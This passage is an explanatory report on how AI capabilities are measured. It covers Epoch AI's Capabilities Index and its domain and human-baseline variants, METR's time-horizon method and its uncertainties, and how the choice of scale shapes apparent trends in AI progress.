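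The table of scores had many gaps, which Burnham filled by using the scores of the five most similar models. This may have made the models look more consistent than they are, and with a component so close to the noise level, the exact weights are uncertain. But the pattern agrees with the residuals that Ho and colleagues found, and with Anthropic's known focus on coding. (The two analyses used essentially the same data, so this is not independent confirmation.)

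Burnham considers two reasons why one dimension might dominate. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, a high index score would also suggest that a model will do well on tasks nobody has trained for, but in the contingent world it would be only weak evidence of that.

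Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because intensive work on coding did not make Claude equally strong at mathematics. Burnham thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But such training could transfer well to other tasks. A better test would be whether general capability predicts scores on a benchmark unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

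### Separate indices for mathematics, coding and cybersecurity

A model that is very good at one thing can have a low ECI. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for individual domains, which it describes in *Domain-specific ECI*. For mathematics, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only its mathematics scores. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates a domain score only for models with at least two results between 5% and 95% in that domain.

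Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) used these indices to compare generations of Claude. Most generations, including recent ones, scored above their general ECI on software engineering. They scored below it on mathematics, although that gap may be closing. The gap was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The domain indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at coding than at mathematics. Suppose models' mathematical skill grows twice as fast as their general capability. Scores on mathematics benchmarks will then climb quickly, but the general fit has only one capability value per model, so it assigns those benchmarks steeper slopes. A Math ECI calculated with the same slopes then rises at the same overall pace as the general index. The domain indices can still show a sudden jump by one model or developer.

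The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI calculates a separate Cyber ECI by adding 34 of them and fitting the whole scale again with least squares. An earlier version, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, used about fifteen. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), which the general index could easily have missed.

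### People on the same scale

The ECI launched without a human baseline, as Epoch AI acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Adding one looks simple because the fit treats models like students taking a test and could treat people the same way. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this by entering groups of people, from average adults to top performers, as if they were extra models, using scores from published studies.

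When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, average people received a higher capability score than experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI. The fit rates such tests as difficult, so it gives a lot of credit for a high score. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, on which they scored lower.

Human scores on two benchmarks show the problem. Crowd workers solved 77% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. With the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI gives for that benchmark, this corresponds to an ECI of about 151, slightly above GPT-5. But on GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best models now score above 90%. That result would put people far below GPT-5, so no single ECI fits both scores.

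Missing data make this worse, since most groups had only two to four scores. When the lab filled in estimates for tests that people had not taken, most of the expert groups moved above average people, but average people still ranked too high. The lab's main analysis instead dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. This produced a sensible order:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
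|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

These numbers use a scale like the one in Ho and colleagues, not the published ECI scale. Removing tests on which people easily beat AI also makes the models look stronger relative to people. The result applies to technical exam questions and does not show how models compare with people in general.

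### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four axes, which allows people to be ahead of AI models on puzzles and behind them on science. Each test-taker, human or AI, has four abilities, and each benchmark has four positive weights that reflect how much it depends on each ability. To predict a score, we multiply each ability by its weight, add up the results and subtract the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function then turns this into an expected score, which is never below the score from guessing.

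The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This may be unrealistic for tasks that require several skills at once. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills, but the fit did not converge.

The data are very sparse for a model this complicated. Only 6% of the table is filled, so the average test-taker has about six scores. Estimating one ability per test-taker leaves about five of those scores to help estimate the benchmarks and check the fit, while estimating four abilities leaves only two. At first, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes that explained the scores about equally well.

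The lab dealt with this by adding two assumptions as priors. The first fixes the order of some of the nine human groups, so that, for example, an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability. That alone did not make the runs agree. The second is that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, will probably improve on the previous one, and by more if more time has passed, though the data can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs of the final version found the same four axes, which the lab named after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

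| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, since the newest models have not taken these tests |

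These results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest the comparison on fluid intelligence may already be out of date. The last axis may reflect the age of the tests more than a distinct skill.

To check whether the extra axes helped, the lab estimated how well each version would predict a score left out of the fit. The measure is the sum of the log probability densities that a version assigns to the left-out scores, so higher is better. The four-axis version beat the single-axis one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. It beat a three-axis version by 191 points and a four-axis version without the two assumptions by 107. Most of the gain over a single axis therefore came from the extra axes rather than the two assumptions.

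That is much stronger evidence against a single dimension than Zhu's small gain. But unlike Zhu's test, the lab's comparison included people and the puzzles they do well on, where a single axis is bound to fail. It doesn't show how much four axes would help for comparing AI models alone.

Even the final version did not place the human groups consistently. Four of the ten runs used the same axes as the other six but put the human groups about 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities, on average, and also placed 18 older or smaller AI models differently. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. In the majority solution, the best models would overtake committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. In the other, the best models would soon be ahead of every human group on those tasks but were still behind average people on fluid intelligence. More human scores on agentic benchmarks would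 help settle this, since the current ones rest on a handful of measurements.

The four-axis version also has a drawback for studying trends because, unlike the ECI, it assumes that new releases tend to be better. When a recent model has few scores, part of its apparent progress comes from this assumption.

An alternative is to define the abilities before looking at any model's results. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, using written descriptions of each level. They then estimated how demanding a question each AI model could handle on each scale. These estimates do not depend on which other models are in the study. The results suggest that abilities can improve separately. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length mainly improved abilities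 such as logical and quantitative reasoning.

### How the mix of skills affects the trend

If skills improve at different speeds, the measured rate of progress depends on which skills the benchmarks test. Suppose scientific skill rises by 10 points a year and agentic skill by 20. An average that gives science 80% of the weight rises by 12 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the average rises by 18 points a year, 50% faster, although neither skill is improving faster than before.

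The ECI is partly protected against this. When many models take both kinds of test, the fit can account for the faster rise in agentic scores by giving those benchmarks steeper slopes. But it can't correct for a change that happens after the science tests saturate. If developers then put more effort into agentic skills, the newer benchmarks will show faster progress, and the saturated science tests won't show that science has fallen behind. Such a shift is one possible explanation for the index's faster growth since 2024.

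Krakauer tried to measure such shifts by calculating how far the direction of the first principal component turned as new models came out. With four older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, adding a model never turned it by more than 0.6 degrees. With the harder GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. This is still a small turn, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the old and new directions, and the result depends heavily on one model in a sample of 19.

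Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Models may have become more specialised, but the later group contains only four models. With four models, the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. GSM8K had also stopped separating the leading models by then, so more of the remaining variation in its scores was noise.

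## Time horizons as a composite measured in human working time

An ECI of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know how other models score. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models in a more familiar unit, the time people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

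### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The method has four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. Each AI model attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, or six times in METR's more recent tests. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
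3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success, p, from the human time, t: ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − s log₂ t. The constants a and s differ from model to model.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The logit is zero there, so the horizon is 2^(a/s).

METR also reports 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly five times shorter. This implies that s is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length lowers the logit by 0.6. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve then gives these probabilities:

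| Human time | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Success rates at a given task length are averages over many tasks, and on most individual tasks a model either usually succeeds or usually fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular model.

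### The same formula with a measured difficulty

METR's curve is the two-parameter formula of item response theory in a different notation. If we write C for log₂ of the horizon and D for log₂ of the human time, the equation in step 3 becomes

p = σ(s(C − D)).

The ECI estimates the difficulty D from the scores of all the models. METR measures D by timing people on the tasks, so it only has to estimate the constants for each AI model.

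Measuring tasks in human working time avoids several problems with combining benchmarks. Minutes fix the zero point and the unit, so METR needs no reference benchmark or anchor models. It also needs no bridge models, because a three-minute task and a three-hour task have known positions on the scale even if no AI model has attempted both. METR fits a separate curve to each model, so results for a new model don't change the horizons of older ones.

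METR's method gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the usual two-parameter version gives each question its own. Two models' curves can therefore cross, with one model ahead at 50% reliability and the other ahead at 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared METR's method with a version that gives all models the same slope. The shared slope predicted results on held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the formula is essentially Rasch's, and models rank in the same order at every task length.

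Measuring difficulty in human time works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI models, using the models' results as well as the human times. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. On METR's chart, going from 3 to 30 minutes is the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten, but in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis the first step added much less difficulty.

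Allowing for the flat stretch improved the predictions, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It also moved some of those models' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the models' abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the simpler shared-slope fit, and matched them more closely than the improved horizons did. A model's position on the chart depends on its results across the whole suite, so a local kink in the relation between time and difficulty barely moves it. In practice, METR's chart is therefore close to an ordinary capability index with human times as labels, which are least accurate between 2 and 30 minutes.

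### Three sets of tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

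One of the shortest tasks is to identify the shell script among four files, and it takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. In a nine-minute task, the model must find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in a 56-minute task it writes a script to convert data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

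Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks because even HCAST's shortest tasks, which take people about one minute, are too hard for models from before 2023. They did so before seeing how AI models performed on the SWAA tasks. HCAST's designers mostly aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest ones they could find. This is an advantage over tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were selected because the models of the day got them wrong.

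The sets differ in format as well as length. Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice, so a model can earn points by guessing, while the longer tasks require it to use tools over many steps. A mismatch where the sets meet could bend the trend even if the speed of progress had not changed.

HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one will often solve the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This only partly solves the benchmark-splitting problem, because adding near-copies of a task still increases the family's influence, though less than proportionally.

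### The Time Horizon 1.1 revision

METR (2026) released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but most of the changes in the results came from the new tasks and chance.

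| Model | Original horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

(METR corrected a further mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so later figures for the same models may differ a little.)

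Nearly all the new values lie within the old confidence intervals. But the values for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the estimated rate of growth rose by about a quarter without any change in the AI models. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, though METR did not retest the three earliest models and kept their old values.

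METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The trend therefore still depends on the choice of tasks, even when they are measured in human time. Two tasks that each take people four hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so including one rather than the other affects every model's horizon.

### Converting capability scores into minutes

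The ECI and the time horizon use different data and different ways of measuring difficulty, so comparing them is a useful check on both. Ho and colleagues took the models that appear in both data sets and fitted a straight line between capability score and the logarithm of METR's horizon. They used about 60% of the models for the fit and the rest to test it. With the horizon in minutes, the result was

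horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula explained 85% of the variance in log horizons. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Some of this agreement is expected because both measures rise over time. Most single-benchmark scores also rise over time, so the formula's advantage over them is more informative.

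In the formula, adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. At the rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found for the best models, horizons should grow by a factor of

exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6 a year.

The doubling time is 12 × ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55), or 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give about four months in a footnote and about five in their main text. The confidence interval for the yearly gain corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months, not counting any error in the formula itself.

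The same progress therefore looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other. If a model starts at GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and its successors gain exactly 0.55 a year, the formula gives:

| Year | Capability | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours |

The first year adds 25 minutes to the horizon and the third adds 24 hours, but the capability score rises by the same amount in both. Neither column is the one correct measure of progress. METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where they also form a nearly straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's results give some support for treating equal ratios of time as equal steps in difficulty. But someone who wants to know how much longer a project AI can take on will care about the hours.

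The formula is approximate, despite its decimal places. It implies that the horizon grew 48-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The growth was 26-fold in METR's original measurements, which Ho and colleagues used, and 61-fold in Time Horizon 1.1.

### Whose time?

For most people, "two hours of work" is easier to grasp than a capability of 2.6. The two hours are working time for the professionals METR hires in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have an average of about five years of relevant experience. They see each task for the first time, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, not to someone who knows the project.

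The measured length of a task depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix real issues in METR's own code. A task that takes a contractor one hour would therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 5 to 18 is equivalent to about 9 to 17 months of AI progress.

Multiplying all the human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the doubling time. If the times were twice as long, every horizon would double and the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for errors in the human times, found roughly this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling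 time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. If a single group had done both, the gap between the task lengths would be 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and growth over that range would be about 11% faster than METR's chart shows.

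Failed human attempts are another source of error. On the longer tasks in the original suite, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR leaves the failures out of its averages. A task that half of the professionals gave up on is probably harder than the other half's times suggest. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein agrees that failures contain information but says that using them well would take more attempts per task. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

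Human time also leaves out expertise, as METR intends. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that many benchmarks already measure difficulty by how few people can solve a problem, and AI models do very well on them while failing at longer, more ordinary jobs. Task length is meant to better reflect the number of actions a job requires. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure how rare a model's skills are, which is much of what GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath measure.

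### Outside software

A time horizon describes performance on tasks like METR's, which are mostly software work with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messier work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance on both improved at similar rates.

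METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In some domains, human time may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time correlated little with AI success, and a later study that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

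METR can include a task only if someone has measured or estimated how long a human takes to do it. As a result, the time horizon covers a few hundred tasks, most of them in software, and far fewer subjects than the ECI.

### Uncertainty at the long end

METR's suite saturates like any other benchmark. Once a model can solve most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few results near the end of the scale. Suppose all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours. With the slope of 0.6 used above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 80% of them on average, and one with an 80-hour horizon would solve 88%. If each task is either always solved or never solved, the standard error of a score on 31 tasks is about 7 percentage points, so the test could barely distinguish the two models.

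The human times are also least reliable for those 31 tasks. People had completed timed attempts for only 5 of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Across the whole suite, 29% of the task lengths rely on an expert's estimate.

The tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

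Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond the present range. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 30-hour tasks, horizons would jump when models reached tasks of that length, and METR's logistic fit would not show why.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update covers the abilities that matter most for automating AI research, and includes both the time horizon and METR's own composite, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would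 take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the new horizons are about a working week for the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, towards the fast end of the range of 3.4 to 5.0 months implied by Ho and colleagues' estimates.

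Their formula also comes close to the new horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which is about a working week, or 40 hours. The model's latest ECI of 169 corresponds to about 3.4 on their scale, which gives a horizon of 57 hours. Its earlier score of 166 gives 36 hours. The agreement is better than one might expect from a formula fitted to models with horizons of a few hours or less, but it is partly luck. Each ECI point changes the predicted horizon by 17%, so the three-point revision was enough to move the prediction from below 40 hours to above it.

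Models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on problems whose answers a program can check, and most of the tasks used to measure the time horizon are of that kind. Somebody has to judge open-ended work, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

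The gap may be just as wide in everyday use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and some from differences in how the companies estimate human time. But in Naam's comparison, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, and a constant error from either source would not explain the slower growth.

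## How much of the smooth trend comes from the method

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (about 13 points on the published ECI scale). The line's shape is meaningful only if equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of capability. This is sometimes called the y-axis problem. Nguyen and Fithian note that critics have published many objections to METR's time-horizon chart since 2025, on Substack, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and several apply equally to the ECI.

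People often mix up three complaints about the trend line: that it may depend on how many tests people write, on arbitrary units, or on how people design new tests to suit the latest models. The method handles the number of tests fairly well, but handles the other two much less well.

### Counting tests

Suppose designers have produced a long ladder of benchmarks, each δ units harder than the one before, all with the same slope α. A model's total score over the whole ladder is

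S(C) = Σ σ(α(C − jδ)),

where j numbers the benchmarks. If capability rises by δ, the model does as well on each benchmark as it used to do on the next easier one. Here is an example with α = 4 and δ = 0.5:

| Benchmark difficulty | Score at C = 1.0 | Score at C = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 2% |
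| Total | 250% | 350% |

The total has risen by 100 percentage points, or one benchmark. It therefore rises by 1/δ benchmarks for each unit of capability, and by r/δ a year if capability grows by r a year. The slope α does not affect this rate. The sum of the S-curves is almost straight even though each curve is strongly bent. In this example, the total's rate of increase varies by only about 0.2% as capability grows.

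With r = 0.55 and a benchmark every 0.5 units, the total rises by 1.1 benchmarks a year. If designers add benchmarks until there is one every 0.25 units, the total rises by 2.2 a year, although AI is improving no faster. The number of benchmarks that models have "solved" rises at the same rate, but in steps. Both measures will accelerate if people start writing more closely spaced tests.

An average has the opposite problem when harder tests replace old ones. If the tests' difficulty rises as fast as the models' capability, the average score stays the same. This is common in school testing. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial on educational testing, Briggs simulates 1,000 students in each of four American school grades, from third to sixth. Average ability rises by 1.8 logits from the first of these grades to the last, but each grade takes a harder test than the one before.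 The average scores out of 20 are 10.2, 10.5, 10.3 and 9.7, so they don't show the increase in ability.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is an average of this kind, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* had to relink the index's versions before measuring progress.

### How the joint fit removes the effect

The ECI avoids this problem because the fit estimates how hard each benchmark is. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 4, and a model scores 50% on the easier one. It should score 27% on the harder one if they are 0.25 units apart, and 12% if they are 0.5 units apart. The fit can therefore estimate the distance between two benchmarks from the scores of models that took both. Adding a third benchmark halfway between them gives another measurement of the same models, but does not add to their estimated capability.

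Briggs shows that this works on the simulated students. Ten shared questions link each grade's test to the next grade's. The linked estimates of average ability are 0, 0.82, 1.38 and 1.78, compared with true values of 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8. But the simulated answers follow the Rasch model exactly, so the example shows only that the correction works when its assumptions are true.

Writing more tests doesn't by itself make the index grow. But the number of tests in each subject affects how much that subject counts, which can change the measured growth rate if some skills improve faster than others.

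The equation contains no release dates or training compute, so the straight line doesn't come from an assumption of steady progress. If someone shuffled the release dates of all 179 models, every capability estimate would stay the same, but the points on the chart would scatter instead of following a line.

Dates can still affect the result indirectly, because models have mostly taken tests from their own period. If old and new tests differ systematically in a way the equation doesn't allow for, the difference will look like a change in AI capability over time.

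### The same predictions on a curved scale

Even a perfect fit would leave the choice of units open, because replacing every capability C with X = e^C and every difficulty D with Y = e^D doesn't change the predicted scores. We can check this by multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by e^(αC):

σ(α(C − D)) = e^(αC)/(e^(αC) + e^(αD)) = X^α/(X^α + Y^α).

A steady gain of 0.55 a year in C is growth of 73% a year in X, which doubles about every 15 months.

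We can also transform the scale so that progress appears to slow. Let W = 1 − e^(−C), which rises with C but never reaches 1. With the same steady gain in C, each year's gain in W is 42% smaller than the last.

The choice of scale matters when asking, as many people did in 2025, whether GPT-5 was as big an advance as GPT-4 had been. The values of C below come from a version of Ho and colleagues' fit that includes models from before 2023.

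| | C | X = e^C | W = 1 − e^(−C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 5.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 2.61 | 13.6 | 0.93 |
| Jump to GPT-5 divided by jump to GPT-4 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.75 |

Ho and colleagues were puzzled that people seemed less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4, even though they estimated that GPT-5 was the larger jump. They suggest that the many releases between the two models made the change less noticeable, and that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because the early data are sparse. The choice of scale could also explain this. Someone whose idea of capability is closer to W would consider GPT-5 the smaller jump, which is also consistent with the benchmark scores.

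### What survives a change of scale

Any increasing transformation preserves the order of the models, so GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on all three scales. It also doesn't change the predicted scores or the date when we expect the best model to reach 50% on some benchmark. If one company matches another's best model seven months later, the gap is seven months whether we measure capability in C, X or W. "Seven months behind" is therefore a safer description of a gap than "eight points behind".

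The ranking of AI models also stays fairly stable when researchers change the data and the statistical model. Krsteski and colleagues built a ranking from individual agent tasks, using the simpler Rasch model. Its rank correlation with Epoch AI's ranking was 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics, about the same as for general capability.

Claims about the size of differences in capability, such as "capability has grown at a constant rate", "progress is accelerating" or "this model is halfway between those two", can be true on one scale and false on another that fits the scores equally well.

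Epoch AI agrees that the absolute rate of growth on its index is meaningless, but says that relative changes in the rate show faster or slower progress. This is correct if the only arbitrary choices are the zero point and the size of the unit. Doubling every number on the scale, for example, doubles the rate in every year, so the ratio between any two years' rates stays the same.

The argument doesn't work for a curved scale, though. If C grows steadily for three years, then at the end X is growing 5.2 times as fast as at the beginning, and W is growing 0.19 times as fast. We can trust the ratio of the final rate to the initial rate only if we already have a reason to prefer C.

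Sudden changes are an important exception. If g(C) is a smooth new scale, its growth rate is g′(C) times the growth rate of C, by the chain rule. C is almost the same just before and just after a sudden change, so g′(C) is too, and the ratio of the two growth rates barely changes. A rate that suddenly doubles therefore doubles on every smooth scale, while a gradual speed-up may come entirely from the choice of scale. A sharp bend, such as the one that several measures show in 2024, is in this respect better evidence than the straightness of the line on either side. But this assumes that the scale itself has no bend at the same place, which it could have if the tests changed at about the same time.

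### Are there reasons to prefer one scale?

Specialists in educational testing have disagreed for decades about whether a five-point gain means the same thing for weak and strong students. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reviews the debate because school systems wanted to judge teachers by how much their students' scores had risen, which requires gains to be comparable in this way. In 1975 Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, replaced the usual ability scale with a nonlinear version of it and wrote that there was no firm basis for preferring the original.

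Ballou thinks this goes too far, because the usual scale contains information that most curved scales lose. If Ben has the same chance of solving a hard question as Ann has of solving an easy one, the gap in ability between them exactly offsets the difference in difficulty. If the gap between Cara and Dan offsets the difference between the same two questions, we have a reason to call the two ability gaps equal. They are equal on the usual scale but not on most curved scales.

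This is a good argument against W, where the two gaps would be different sizes for no obvious reason. It is weaker against X, where the gaps become equal ratios, so that Ben's ability would be, say, twice Ann's and Dan's would be twice Cara's. Someone still has to decide whether to compare abilities by subtracting or by dividing.

The argument also works only if the same gaps in ability come out equal whichever pair of questions we use to compare them. Ballou thinks real test data come close to this at best, and that each student answers too few questions to check it properly. The shortage is much worse for the ECI, which had about seven scores per model in Ho and colleagues' data.

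Even with perfect data, there can be more than one good scale. Ballou imagines a factory that rotates its workers among its machines and records each pair's daily output. A measurement expert finds a scale on which the worker's and machine's contributions add together. An engineer discovers that output is the share of time the worker pays attention multiplied by the share of time the machine runs properly. The expert's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's.

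Suppose three of the workers are attentive 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. On the expert's scale, the gaps between them are equal, because each worker is 1.5 times as attentive as the one before. On the engineer's scale, the gaps are 20 and 30 percentage points. Both scales are correct, so the factory owner has to decide which is more useful, and would probably choose the engineer's for setting wages.

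Ballou also tested whether the usual scale matches what people mean by learning. In an informal survey, Ballou asked 108 staff and graduate students in his department to compare two students who each answer two of seven questions correctly, and later answer all seven. One student's questions are easy, mostly addition and subtraction, while the other's include fractions, polynomials and solid geometry. Ballou asked which student had to learn more mathematics. On a Rasch scale, both learned the same amount, but only 15 people gave that answer. Another 47 chose the student with the hard questions, 13 chose the other student, and 33 said there was no way to tell. Ballou says some people had in mind how long the learning would take, which is reasonable to consider but is not part of the scale.

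The ECI has the same property. If two benchmarks have the same slope, going from 10% to 90% counts as the same amount of progress on both, even if one tests school word problems and the other tests research mathematics.

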